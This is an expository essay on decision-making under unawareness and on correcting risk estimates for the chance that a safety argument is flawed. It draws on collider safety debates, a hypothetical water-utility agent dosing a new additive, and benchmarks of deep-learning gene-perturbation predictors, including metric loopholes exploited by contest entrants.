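Once somebody has thought of the missing possibility, the agent has to fit it into its existing beliefs. In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this called reverse Bayesianism. It requires the new beliefs to preserve the relative likelihoods of the old events (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021, *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*). Suppose the agent thought that the additive would clear the water with probability 90% and do nothing with probability 10%, and then learns about the crust. It could give metal release a probability of 20% and reduce the others to 72% and 8%, or choose 60% and reduce them to 36% and 4%. Both revisions keep the old ratio of nine to one. The rule doesn't determine the probability of the new event, which the water utility most needs to know. Chakravarty and colleagues suggest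 a further assumption that restricts the choice.

Wenmackers and Romeijn also preserve the old ratios. When the inspector thinks of contaminated strips, she takes some probability from the catch-all for the new hypothesis, as if she had included it from the start, and then applies the old evidence to it. If the three explanations started out equally probable, contaminated strips are now 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen. Even if she had initially thought them only a thousandth as probable as a careless kitchen, they would now be about three times as probable.

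Keeping the old ratios is not always reasonable. Suppose a water utility thinks brown water is equally likely to come from the mains or the treatment works, then learns of a bacterium that lives only in iron mains and discolours the water. Reverse Bayesianism would keep the two sources equally likely, even though the utility now knows of another way the mains could be the cause. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson ask whether the Bayesian practice of changing beliefs as little as possible extends to new ideas. According to a talk abstract from Stockholm University, they conclude that the ratio rule is not generally appropriate and that only a more restricted principle is defensible.

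Other researchers have modified the rule. *Awareness revision and belief extension* (Roussos 2024) responds to the philosopher Anna Mahtani's counterexamples by separating two steps. The agent first revises its set of possibilities, then extends its beliefs to the new set. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to rule out states that the agent previously thought possible. Schipper (2025) goes further in a preliminary note. An agent that isn't fully confident in its prior may drop it altogether on becoming aware of something new. Schipper's version seems natural for the water utility, because engineers who learn that the pipe walls react with the additive have reason to doubt the whole simulation, including its forecast that the water will clear.

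An agent that accepts new hypotheses can also lose the guarantee of learning the truth. Sterkenburg and de Heide imagine a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and an agent that already has the correct hypothesis. People keep proposing new hypotheses, each of which makes tails certain on the next toss. If the agent keeps giving each new hypothesis a little more than 10% of its probability, its forecast for tails will repeatedly rise above the true 10% and never converge. After only ten tosses, a hypothesis tailored to the past results can reach that share from a prior probability of just 1 in 200.

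Sterkenburg and de Heide restore convergence by limiting the total prior available to new hypotheses and by treating each one as if it had predicted the past as well as the agent did. The old evidence then counts neither for nor against a new hypothesis. This protects the agent from tailored hypotheses, but the food inspector could no longer use her five positive tests as evidence that the strips were contaminated, and would have to test something else. The limit on the total prior also revives a worry that the philosopher John Earman raised about the catch-all. If the catch-all starts with 10% and each new hypothesis gets half of what is left, the fifth gets only 0.3%, however good it is.

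Another approach is to plan for surprises before they happen. *Awareness of unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2017) models a decision maker who assigns both a probability and a utility to discovering unknown consequences. Suppose the water utility's agent gives the additive a 10% chance of a consequence it can't imagine, and otherwise values the result at 1, against 0 for leaving the water alone. If $u$ is the value it assigns to the unimaginable consequence, dosing is the better choice when $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1u > 0$, or $u > -9$. The model derives these numbers from the decision maker's choices, so they make its attitude to the unknown explicit and consistent, but they are not evidence about what the additive will do to the pipes.

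### Agents that add what they missed

Some researchers have built learning agents that extend their own list of possibilities. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that grows barley. After it has learned from several harvests which seed and fertiliser to use, many of its crops come out deformed one year. A neighbouring farmer explains that a fungus spreads in hot weather and that fungicide protects against it. The agent didn't know about either, so it has to add the fungus to its model as a new variable and fungicide as a new action, then work out what causes what and how much each factor matters. It can't check past harvests for fungus because it never recorded whether fungus was present.

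Innes and colleagues tested their agent on randomly generated decision problems, and it learned the best policy even when it started out unaware of factors critical to success. They assume, however, that the expert knows the whole problem and always gives sincere, competent and relevant advice. Nobody knows that much about the additive. Their problems also consist of separate decisions, so a ruined harvest has no effect on the next one. That lets the barley farmer learn about the fungus after losing a crop, but the utility needs to know about the crust before it opens the valve.

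*When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that learns without an expert. Through trial and error over many episodes, the agent estimates how much reward it can expect from each state on its list of the environment's states. When it reaches a state that isn't on the list, it takes the action with the highest estimated value on average across the listed states. It then adds the new state to the list and gives it the average value of the others.

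This choice is deliberately optimistic. The algorithm keeps an upper limit on each state's possible value so that it doesn't neglect a good state. Zhu and colleagues assume that, with high probability, no unknown state is worth more than the average known state, so the average can serve as the upper limit for a new state. They prove that starting a new state at any fixed fraction of the average could fail to give an upper limit. They also prove that, when new states start at the average, the agent's shortfall per episode compared with the best possible policy shrinks towards zero. With high probability, the agent also finds every state within the first $\sqrt{T}$ of its $T$ episodes, for example within the first 100 of 10,000.

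This optimism is reasonable for the agent because its mistakes have limited consequences. Each episode ends after a fixed number of steps, and the agent goes back to the same starting point. Zhu and colleagues also assume that any action in any state has some chance of leading to any other state, so there are no traps. An agent that visits a terrible state loses at most the rest of one episode, and learns to avoid it. The water utility can't return the town to its starting point after a mistake. If metals are coming off the pipe walls, treating the situation as average is the wrong default. The action that usually works best might be flushing the mains, which would loosen more of the crust.

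### Estimating the chance of something new

There is one situation where an analyst can put a number on unlisted possibilities without naming them. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited Alan Turing with the idea. If a log contains $N$ observations, and $N_1$ of them are of a type that occurs only once in the log, then

$$P(\text{next observation is of a new type}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}.$$

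Suppose the utility has logged 200 incidents, such as burst pipes and failed pumps, and 30 of them are of a type seen only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next incident will be of a new type is 30/200, or 15%.

Suppose a log of 200 incidents includes 30 that are the only ones of their type. If we take one incident out of the log at random, there is a 15% chance that none of the other 199 shares its type. The next incident should have about the same chance of being a new type, as long as it comes from the same process as the others. If the log instead contained 40 incidents of each of five types, no type would have occurred only once, so the estimated chance would be zero. This makes sense for a process that has produced only five types in 200 incidents.

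The estimate fails for the additive because dosing changes the process. Two towns could have identical logs, each with 30 one-off incidents out of 200, but the additive might not affect the pipe walls in the first town and might dissolve the crust in the second. The formula uses only the log, so it gives 15% for both. Once dosing starts, 15% may still be about right in the first town, but in the second the next incident will almost certainly be of a new type.

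The utility could try to treat the additive as one case in a repeated process. It would log first uses of new additives at many utilities and count how often one caused a kind of trouble that occurred only once in the log. The resulting estimate would be closer to what the utility needs, but only if the new additive resembles the earlier ones in the relevant ways. Even then, the estimate would not measure how bad a new kind of trouble would be.

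### Unconceived alternatives

Scientists often support a theory by ruling out its rivals, which works only if the true theory is among those considered. Wenmackers and Romeijn cite the physicist Pierre Duhem, who asked in 1906 whether two hypotheses in physics ever cover every possibility. Light might be particles or waves, but he saw no reason why it couldn't be something else.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford turned this worry into a general argument in his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*. He examined past science, especially the nineteenth-century theories of heredity proposed by Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann. He argued that capable scientists repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that their evidence supported just as well and that later scientists came to accept. He concluded that today's scientists are probably in the same position with their own fundamental theories,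 and can't tell which alternatives they are missing.

Michael Devitt, another philosopher, has replied that science now has much better instruments and methods for finding out about the world, so the failures of Victorian biologists are weak evidence about present-day science. This reply is somewhat convincing for well-studied fields. Many people with different interests have studied the chemistry of chlorine in water over the past century, and it would be surprising if they had all missed an important effect. The reply is much less convincing for the additive, which perhaps one team has studied for a few months in clean laboratory glassware.

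Stanford was writing about ideas that had not occurred to anyone in a scientific community. An agent can also overlook things that other people know. A corrosion chemist may know that some additives loosen mineral crusts, even if nobody who built the simulation does, and the utility could find this out by asking. If nobody has thought of the mechanism, the utility could still dose a short, isolated length of old main that serves no customers and measure what comes out.

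## The chance that the safety argument itself is wrong

Suppose the water utility's agent consults a corrosion chemist, adds the mineral crust to its simulation and reruns it. Its new safety analysis puts the chance of a mass poisoning at one in a billion. The analysis could still contain a simple mistake. For example, someone may have entered a decay rate per hour in a field meant for a rate per minute.

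Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a figure like this is only the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. Write $X$ for the disaster, $A$ for the argument being sound and $\neg A$ for its being flawed. Then

$$P(X) = P(A)\,P(X \mid A) + P(\neg A)\,P(X \mid \neg A).$$

The agent has calculated $P(X \mid A)$, but the town cares about $P(X)$. In Ord and colleagues' example, a report gives one in a billion, and the argument looks so solid that it has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. Even if it is flawed, disaster is unlikely, again 1 in 1,000. The total is

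$$10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 1.001 \times 10^{-6},$$

or about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the disaster did happen, there would be a 99.9% chance that the argument had been flawed.

The catch-all calculation had the same form, with $\tau$ in place of $P(\neg A)$, but $\neg A$ also covers bugs, misread tables and arithmetic errors. Even a report that calls a disaster impossible only sets $P(X \mid A)$ to zero and leaves the second term unchanged.

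Correcting for the chance that the safety argument is wrong matters when the reported probability is tiny and the stakes are huge. An extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire is negligible, but the same chance of a billion deaths amounts to a thousand expected deaths.

### Theory, model and calculation

To estimate $P(A)$, Ord and colleagues break it into the probabilities that the background theory is adequate ($T$), that the model is adequate given the theory ($M$), and that the calculations are correct ($C$):

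$$P(A) = P(T)\,P(M \mid T)\,P(C).$$

"Adequate" means accurate enough for the purpose. For an asteroid that might hit the Earth, the theory could be Newtonian mechanics, which isn't exactly true but is often adequate. The model specifies which bodies to include and where they are, and the calculation gives the asteroid's path. Parameter errors and structural errors would both be model failures in this scheme.

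Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age failed because the theory behind it was incomplete. He calculated 20 to 40 million years from the planet's temperature and the conduction of heat, but radioactivity, which also heats the Earth, was unknown at the time. A geologist who left out radioactivity today would be making a modelling error instead. The yield forecast for Castle Bravo failed because its model neglected the contribution of lithium-7.

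Calculations also fail for more ordinary reasons. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another was written for metric ones. A search routine in the standard Java libraries contained a bug that went unnoticed for nine years because it affected only very large lists. A program that has passed all its usual tests can therefore still fail on a new kind of input.

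For the additive, the agent might be 99.9% confident in the theory, 95% in the model and 99% in the calculations. Multiplying these gives a 94% chance that the argument is sound, which leaves a 6% chance that it is flawed.

### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues look for error rates that might give a rough value for $P(\neg A)$. Journals retract about 6 per 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. A statistical model suggests that the retraction rate would rise to between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones. Ord and colleagues treat this estimate as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, since many seriously flawed papers are never retracted.

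Ord and colleagues estimate how often calculations go wrong using data from hospitals, where staff do simple sums with lives at stake. About 5% of drug administrations involve an error, and 15–40% of those errors concern the dose, so roughly 1–2% of doses are wrong. Risk analysts are probably better at arithmetic and have more time to check, so Ord and colleagues suggest 1 in 1,000 as a reasonable error rate per simple calculation. They also cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results were flawed, and audits that found errors in about 88% of real-world spreadsheets.

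These figures are old and measure different things. The flaws in the journal sample were largely rounding and transcription errors, most of which would presumably leave a paper's conclusion intact. If every such slip counts as a flaw, $P(X \mid \neg A)$ must be lower, because most flawed arguments would still have true conclusions. Multiplying the 88% for spreadsheets by a probability of disaster that assumes a fatal error would greatly exaggerate the risk. The retraction figures suit the formula better, though a biomedical paper may be a poor guide to a safety report in physics or water treatment.

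### The strangelet bound

The collider debates of 1999–2008 show the kinds of flaws that can occur in safety arguments made by very capable people. In 1999, members of the public worried that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the US that smashes gold nuclei together, might destroy the Earth. Most of the attention went to strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that contain strange quarks as well as the two kinds in ordinary nuclei. A stable, negatively charged strangelet could attract and absorb nuclei, growing until it had consumed the planet.

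Physicists usually answered such worries by pointing out that cosmic rays have struck the Moon at comparable energies for billions of years without destroying it. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, found a gap in this argument. A cosmic ray hits a nucleus at rest, so a strangelet from the collision would travel on at nearly the speed of light and almost certainly break up in the lunar rock. In RHIC two beams collide head-on, so a strangelet might come out slowly enough to survive.

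They therefore turned to collisions between cosmic rays in space, a few of which are also head-on:

1. Let $p$ be the probability that one RHIC collision makes a slow, dangerous strangelet. Cosmic rays that collide in the same way would make them at the same rate.
2. These strangelets would drift in the gas between the stars and end up in new stars. A star like the Sun would contain one with probability of about $10^{16}p$.
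3. A strangelet would convert its star in an explosion like a supernova. Fewer than about five stars per thousand years explode in a typical galaxy, and strangelets can't be behind more than a fraction of them, so $p$ must be below $10^{-19}$.
4. RHIC planned 20 billion collisions a year, which puts the annual risk below 2 in a billion.

Dar and colleagues called this limit "fool-proof" and said it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. The physicist Adrian Kent objected to the second claim in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), because the bound would be consistent with a high probability of destroying the Earth during that time.

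Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in the full argument. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, which is more than a million times the calculated risk of 2 in a billion. The two figures are not directly comparable, because an error in the argument would not necessarily lead to disaster. The second term of the formula exceeds the calculated risk only if the probability of disaster, given that the argument has failed, is above about 1 in 1.5 million.

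Kent (2000), playing devil's advocate in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, listed ways in which the bound based on the survival of stars could fail. For example, a strangelet that decays after a few seconds would last long enough to do damage at RHIC, but not long enough to reach a star. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the laboratory's own safety review by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, concedes in its revised version that the bound "evaporates" in such a case. The reviewers didn't regard this as serious, because they relied mainly on theory. A disaster would require strange matter to be stable in bulk, small strangelets to last long enough, a heavy-ion collision to produce one, and the stable form of strange matter to have negative charge, and they thought each of these unlikely.

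According to Kent, the first version of the review said that bounds as weak as about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". The reviewers withdrew this claim after he criticised it. He believed the US government had authorised the experiments partly because of the original version, and as far as he knew, nobody at Brookhaven sought new authorisation based on the revised one.

### A flaw that lasted five years

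The review's smallest risk figure was for vacuum decay, in which a violent collision would shift empty space into a more stable state. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. About $10^{47}$ comparable cosmic-ray collisions have occurred in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us, compared with $2 \times 10^{11}$ planned at RHIC. Because none of those cosmic-ray collisions destroyed us, Jaffe and colleagues put the risk from RHIC below $2 \times 10^{-36}$.

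Five years after RHIC began running, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out the flaw in treating our survival as evidence that vacuum decay is rare. Nobody survives a vacuum decay, so all observers will find that their own region has escaped so far, however common such decays are. Our survival doesn't seem to rule out even the possibility that a typical region of the cosmos lasts only 10,000 years.

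Ord and colleagues use this as their main example of a flaw that experts missed. The flaw was real but narrower than they suggest. Tegmark and Bostrom note that the other planets in the solar system are intact and that many very old stars still exist. These observations limit how likely a disaster from strangelets or black holes could be, without relying on the Earth's own survival. Vacuum decay is the only scenario for which they set no limit.

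Tegmark and Bostrom addressed this problem using the age of the Earth. If such catastrophes were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed rather late, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. From this they calculated that a given planet suffers such a catastrophe less than once in a billion years. They assumed that natural collisions are at least 1,000 times as likely as accelerators to cause one, so the risk from accelerators came to less than $10^{-12}$ a year.

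Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the correction "contains a fundamental error". He argued that a danger that can destroy a planet only after the planet has formed poses the same risk to early and late planets, so the Earth's date of formation is not evidence about that danger. This seems right for asteroids and strangelets, but it has little force against vacuum decay, which would destroy a region of space whether or not any planets had formed there. His other objection, which is harder to answer, is that on sufficiently cautious assumptions the safety review supports a factor of only 10, not 1,000, which makes the final bound a hundred times weaker.

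Kent's own 2003 paper overstated one of the strangelet bounds by a factor of two, and he corrected it in 2015 after a reader queried the figures. The error didn't affect his conclusion, so it would count as a flaw only on the broadest definition of $\neg A$.

### Safety arguments in layers

A further worry was that the Large Hadron Collider at CERN might create microscopic black holes if space has extra dimensions of the right kind. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) examine whether such a black hole could swallow the Earth. They give a safety argument, then assume it fails and give another.

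The safety argument begins with the standard expectation that a microscopic black hole would evaporate almost at once, after about $10^{-27}$ seconds. In quantum mechanics, a heavy object decays unless a conservation law prevents it, and no such law would protect a black hole made from ordinary particles.

Suppose black holes produced in a particle collider didn't decay. Cosmic rays would be producing them too, and most would start out with an electric charge. Electric forces would stop the charged ones inside the Earth or the Sun, so if they were dangerous, they would already have done damage there. This argument fails only if the black holes can lose their charge without decaying. But they would lose it through quantum processes much like those that make them evaporate, so it is hard to see how they could lose their charge without evaporating too.

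If black holes are stable and neutral anyway, those from cosmic rays might pass straight through the Earth, while some from the LHC could be trapped in it. Giddings and Mangano calculate how fast a trapped black hole would grow, which depends on the distance at which gravity starts to behave in the familiar way. If this distance is below about 20 nanometres, the black hole would need longer than the remaining life of the solar system to grow to a significant size. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes from cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs, which are stars dense enough to stop them. Astronomers observe white dwarfs at least a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so at least one of these arguments applies at every distance. For each uncertain quantity, Giddings and Mangano also use the value least favourable to safety.

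Ord and colleagues praised this structure but didn't think it settled the matter. They set an illustrative limit of 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people on Earth, $P(X \mid \neg A)\,P(\neg A)$ would have to be below $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$. Even if only one in 10,000 arguments of this quality contained a serious error, the chance of disaster given an error would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without further argument.

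Some physicists were much more confident. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal paper, reports that Mangano mentioned probabilities below $10^{-40}$ at an Oxford conference. The paper objects that the chance that such a figure is wrong is far larger than the figure itself.

### What a second argument adds

If a safety case has two arguments and either would be enough, both have to fail before the case does. The chance of this is

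$$P(\neg A_1, \neg A_2) = P(\neg A_1)\,P(\neg A_2 \mid \neg A_1).$$

Suppose each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both arguments are flawed is 1 in a million. If the second argument is flawed in half the cases where the first is, that chance rises to 1 in 2,000. As in the opening example, the table uses a probability of 1 in a billion if at least one argument is sound and 1 in 1,000 if both are flawed.

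| If the first argument is flawed, the second is flawed in | Chance that both are flawed | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of cases (independent) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 in a billion |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 11 in a billion |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | about 100 in a billion |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | about 500 in a billion |
| 100% (the same flaw) | 1 in 1,000 | about 1,000 in a billion |

An independent second argument reduces the risk by a factor of about 500, while one that shares half the failures of the first only halves it. Two simulations might be near the bottom of the table if both teams learned to treat pipe walls as inert. A simulation and a trial on a length of old main would probably be higher up, though not at the top if the same people chose which metals to look for in both.

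The RHIC safety case used both theory and astronomical evidence, but Kent points out that the two aren't independent. The astronomical bounds depend on theoretical assumptions about how strangelets form, travel and decay. If the theory were wrong, those assumptions might be wrong too.

In the LHC argument, one way the first layer could fail would make the second more likely to hold. If quantum theory is so badly mistaken that black holes don't evaporate, they probably don't lose their charge either, and then the argument from the survival of the Earth and the Sun applies. For this type of error, the two layers together are therefore more reliable than two independent arguments would be.

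Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations, and setting a team that tries to demonstrate a danger against one that tries to assess the risk objectively. They think these methods could often reduce the chance of error by several orders of magnitude. The table shows how much that reduction depends on reviewers not sharing the analysts' mistakes, but it doesn't cover how well reviewers have performed when measured.

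### Objections

Ord and colleagues argue that a flaw in a report of very low risk is more likely to mean the true risk is higher than reported, not lower, because when $P(X \mid A)$ is one in a billion, practically any value of $P(X \mid \neg A)$ will be higher. If a report gave a disaster a 99.9999% chance, the same reasoning would lower the probability.

Scott Alexander makes a similar point in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, with an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. If the model has a bug, you are left with roughly what you believed before you saw it, perhaps 50%. In the additive example, suppose the utility believed before the analysis that one new additive in a hundred causes serious harm. With a 6% chance that the analysis is flawed, the risk is about $0.06 \times 0.01$, or 6 in 10,000, and the analysis's own estimate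 of one in a billion adds almost nothing to it.

Very small probabilities can still be reasonable, as long as they don't depend entirely on a complicated argument being right. Alexander accepts, for example, that Bob's ticket in a lottery with a billion players has a one in a billion chance of winning, because a mistake about how the lottery works gives no reason to favour Bob. The organisers may have rigged the draw, but they are no more likely to have rigged it for him than for anyone else. In the formula, $P(X \mid \neg A)$ is also about one in a billion, so allowing for error doesn't change the estimate.

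Another objection is that the argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible mechanism for this, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. This reply works for pencils but not for the additive, because the additive could cause harm through known kinds of chemistry, and the utility has ten years of experience with undosed water and none with dosed water.

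*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses the same worry, usually called Pascal's mugging. If tiny probabilities count, anyone could block an action by claiming that it might cause a large enough disaster. The paper says this objection has little relevance to risks from AI, its subject, because the claimed probabilities are far from tiny.

I think the most serious difficulty is that nobody knows $P(X \mid \neg A)$. In the opening example, a value of 1 in 1,000 gives a total of about one in a million, but a value of one in a billion would leave the report's figure unchanged. Ord and colleagues accept that this term is the hardest to estimate, and put the burden of proof on those who say it is small. For the LHC, there are good reasons to choose a low value. A flaw in the white-dwarf calculation wouldn't create a black hole. Space would still need the right extra dimensions, and the black hole would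 have to be slow enough for the Earth to hold it, when Giddings and Mangano expect most to escape. The agent has no comparable reasons to choose a low value for the additive, because if its analysis of the pipe walls is wrong, the dissolved metals go straight to the taps.

### Allowing for one's own mistakes

The argument also applies to itself, since Ord and colleagues could be mistaken. They suggest a very pessimistic 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should take safety reports at face value. Someone who accepts this would still put the risk in the opening example at

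$$0.9 \times 10^{-9} + 0.1 \times 10^{-6} \approx 10^{-7},$$

which is a hundred times the reported figure.

An agent can only partly solve the problem by including $P(\neg A)$ in its own safety analysis. Ord and colleagues say that an analysis can allow for the failure of one sub-argument by offering another, as the LHC analysis does. But no argument can fully account for the possibility that it is itself flawed, because that would require a further argument at a higher level. If the agent adds a 6% allowance for error, the new analysis could be wrong about the 6%.

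Rough allowances are much better than none, as the hundredfold correction shows. But the agent set its allowance by checking its model for faults, so the 95% chance it gave the model of being adequate is too high if the model has any fault that the agent doesn't know how to look for.

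## Tests of predictions against measured effects of untried interventions

Dosing the water network once would provide weak evidence about how reliable the utility's forecasts are in general. Biologists can collect much stronger evidence because they can try thousands of interventions on cells in a dish and throw the cells away afterwards. In many studies, a model forecasts the effect of an intervention that was missing from its training data, and the researchers compare the forecast with the measured effect.

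A human cell has about 20,000 genes that code for proteins. The cell uses a gene by copying it into RNA, so the number of copies shows how active the gene is. Researchers can turn a chosen gene up or down with CRISPR, a set of tools that steer a molecule to one place in the DNA. Biologists call this change a perturbation. Researchers can then count the RNA copies of every gene in thousands of single cells. Many genes regulate one another, so perturbing one can raise or lower the activity of dozens or hundreds of others, and a model has to predict all of those changes.

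### Two familiar changes at once

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested how well seven deep-learning models predict the effects of turning up two genes together. Five were foundation models, which had learned general patterns from large collections of cells before being adapted to this task. The data came from leukaemia cells in which researchers had turned up 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on all 100 single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other 62 pairs. The team repeated the test with five random splits of the pairs.

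They compared the models with two baselines, which are forecasts so simple that a useful model ought to beat them. One baseline assumes that nothing changes. The other, the additive baseline, works as follows:

1. Average the activity of every gene in untreated cells. Call this $y^{\varnothing}$.
2. Do the same for cells in which only gene A is turned up ($y^A$), and for cells in which only gene B is ($y^B$).
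3. Add both changes to the untreated level:

$$\hat{y}^{A+B} = y^{\varnothing} + (y^A - y^{\varnothing}) + (y^B - y^{\varnothing}) = y^A + y^B - y^{\varnothing}$$

Suppose a third gene has a level of 3.0 in untreated cells, 3.5 with A turned up and 2.8 with B turned up. The baseline adds the two changes, 0.5 and −0.2, to the untreated level and predicts 3.3 with both turned up. The levels are logarithms, so adding the changes multiplies the effects. If A doubles a gene's activity and B triples it, the baseline predicts a sixfold increase. The procedure involves no learning and uses no data on pairs.

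All seven models had substantially larger errors than the additive baseline on the 1,000 most active genes. The test wasn't biased against the models, since Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' developers to check the code and even gave two of the models the true activity levels of the perturbed genes.

A forecast for a pair is most useful when the two genes interact, so that their joint effect differs from the sum. There were 124,000 combinations of a pair and a measured gene, and 5,035 of them showed a clear interaction. The additive baseline misses every one of these by construction, which gave the models a chance to prove their worth. But none of them found interactions better than the baseline that predicts no change. (That baseline counts as predicting an interaction wherever the two single effects add up to something large.)

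The models mostly predicted that two genes would dampen each other's effects. They rarely predicted a joint effect larger than the sum of the separate effects, and when they did, they were usually wrong. If the utility were combining two treatments, missing such an effect would be the more dangerous error, because the combination would do more than the record of either treatment suggested.

Li, You and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison, with 13 methods and 25 datasets, in *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models*. Additive and linear baselines still often beat the complex models on gene pairs if the training data included the effect of perturbing at least one of the two genes on its own. Most models were most accurate when the training data included the separate effects of both genes, and least accurate when it included neither.

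### A gene the model has never seen changed

If the training data contain no perturbation of a gene, there is no single-gene effect to add. Some models try to predict the effect from what biologists already know about the gene's function. The foundation models are supposed to have learned how genes relate to one another by training on large collections of cells.

For this task, the simplest baseline Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used always predicted the average result of all the perturbations in the training data, whichever gene the researcher perturbed. None of the deep-learning models in this test could consistently beat it.

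A linear model that had learned from perturbations in a different cell line consistently beat every other approach. Learning from large collections of cells without perturbation data gave only a small benefit over random numbers. This is what one would expect, because observing cells gives different information from intervening on them.

### Whether the scores were at fault

Several researchers suspected that the scoring caused this result. In *Diversity by Design*, Mejia, Miller and colleagues (2025) used simulated data and two real datasets to investigate why the average does so well.

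A popular score correlates the predicted change from untreated cells with the measured change. Cells often react to being disturbed in much the same way, whichever gene the researchers chose, and the average change across perturbations captures this shared reaction. In *Systema*, Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025) report that in a large experiment on cells from the retina, 46% of the perturbed cells were in the phase before a cell copies its DNA, compared with 25% of the untreated cells. The paper attributes the difference to damaged chromosomes, which make such cells stop dividing. A model that predicted "the cell stops dividing" every time would get a good score without using any information about the perturbed gene.

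The other problem is that most genes don't react. Suppose a perturbation changes 20 genes out of 8,192, each by one unit. A model that predicts no change has a mean squared error of 20/8,192, or about 0.0024. A model that gets all 20 changes exactly right but is off by 0.1 on every other gene has an error of about 0.01, about four times as large, even though only the second model contains information about the perturbation.

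Mejia and colleagues therefore give each gene a weight $w_i$ that depends on how distinctively it reacted:

$$\text{error} = \sum_i w_i\,(\mu_i - \hat{\mu}_i)^2$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the gene's measured average level and $\hat{\mu}_i$ is the predicted one. To find out how good a forecast could be, they also split the perturbed cells into two halves and used one half to predict the other. On this new scale, the average no longer scored well.

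The October 2025 preprint *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* applied similar reasoning to 14 datasets and 13 scores. It tested how well each score distinguishes something close to a repeat of the experiment from an uninformative guess. On the scores that passed this test, deep-learning models beat the average, the no-change forecast and linear baselines, and in some cases the additive baseline for pairs.

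This reply is strong, because a score shouldn't rank an empty forecast above an informative one, and the models probably do contain some information about individual genes. But the weights come from the measured result, so genes that didn't react get very little weight, and the score barely penalizes a model for predicting changes in them that never happen. Beating an uninformative guess is also a modest achievement for a model meant to replace an experiment.

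Viñas Torné and colleagues agree that common scores are misleading, but they reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested three models on ten datasets and corrected for the reaction that perturbed cells share. After this correction, predicting the effect of perturbing an unseen gene was substantially harder than the usual scores suggest, although some models partly recovered the effects of groups of genes with related functions.

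The comparison by Li and colleagues, which used 24 scores, helps explain how both sides can find support. Correlations between the whole predicted cell and the whole measured cell were above 0.95 for most datasets. A model can achieve this by describing an untreated cell well, since a perturbed cell is nearly the same. But the best method's lists of the genes that changed most overlapped with the real lists by only 56% on average, and most other methods failed to identify these genes reliably in several datasets.

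### A public contest and its loopholes

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, turned this task into a public competition in 2025. It turned down 300 genes in human embryonic stem cells and measured about 300,000 cells, according to its *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*. Entrants received the results for 150 of the genes. According to BiopharmaTrend, another 50 genes were set aside for a live leaderboard and the last 100 for the final ranking. More than 300 teams made a final submission.

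The overall score combined three measures: the average error across all genes, how well a model identified the genes that changed, and a discrimination score. The discrimination score measures whether the prediction for one perturbation is closer to the measured result of that perturbation than to the results of others.

Almost every model did worse than the baseline on average error. The organisers had set a minimum for this part of the score, so an enormous error lowered an entrant's score no more than an error slightly worse than the baseline's. *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025) describes how entrants found that inflating the variance of their predictions or taking logarithms multiplied their scores. Random data transformed in this way sometimes scored higher than the top models.

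The discrimination score shows how such a trick can work. Let $p_i$ be the predicted change in gene $i$ and $t_i$ a measured change, and suppose an entrant multiplies every prediction by a large number $k$. The score uses the sum of the absolute differences, and if no $p_i$ is zero and $k$ is large enough, this is

$$\sum_i |k p_i - t_i| = k\sum_i |p_i| - \sum_i \operatorname{sign}(p_i)\, t_i.$$

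The first term on the right is the same for every measured result that the judges compare with the forecast, so only the second term affects the ranking. That term depends on whether the model predicted the right direction of change for each gene. A forecast that gets the size of every change badly wrong can therefore do better than a cautious one.

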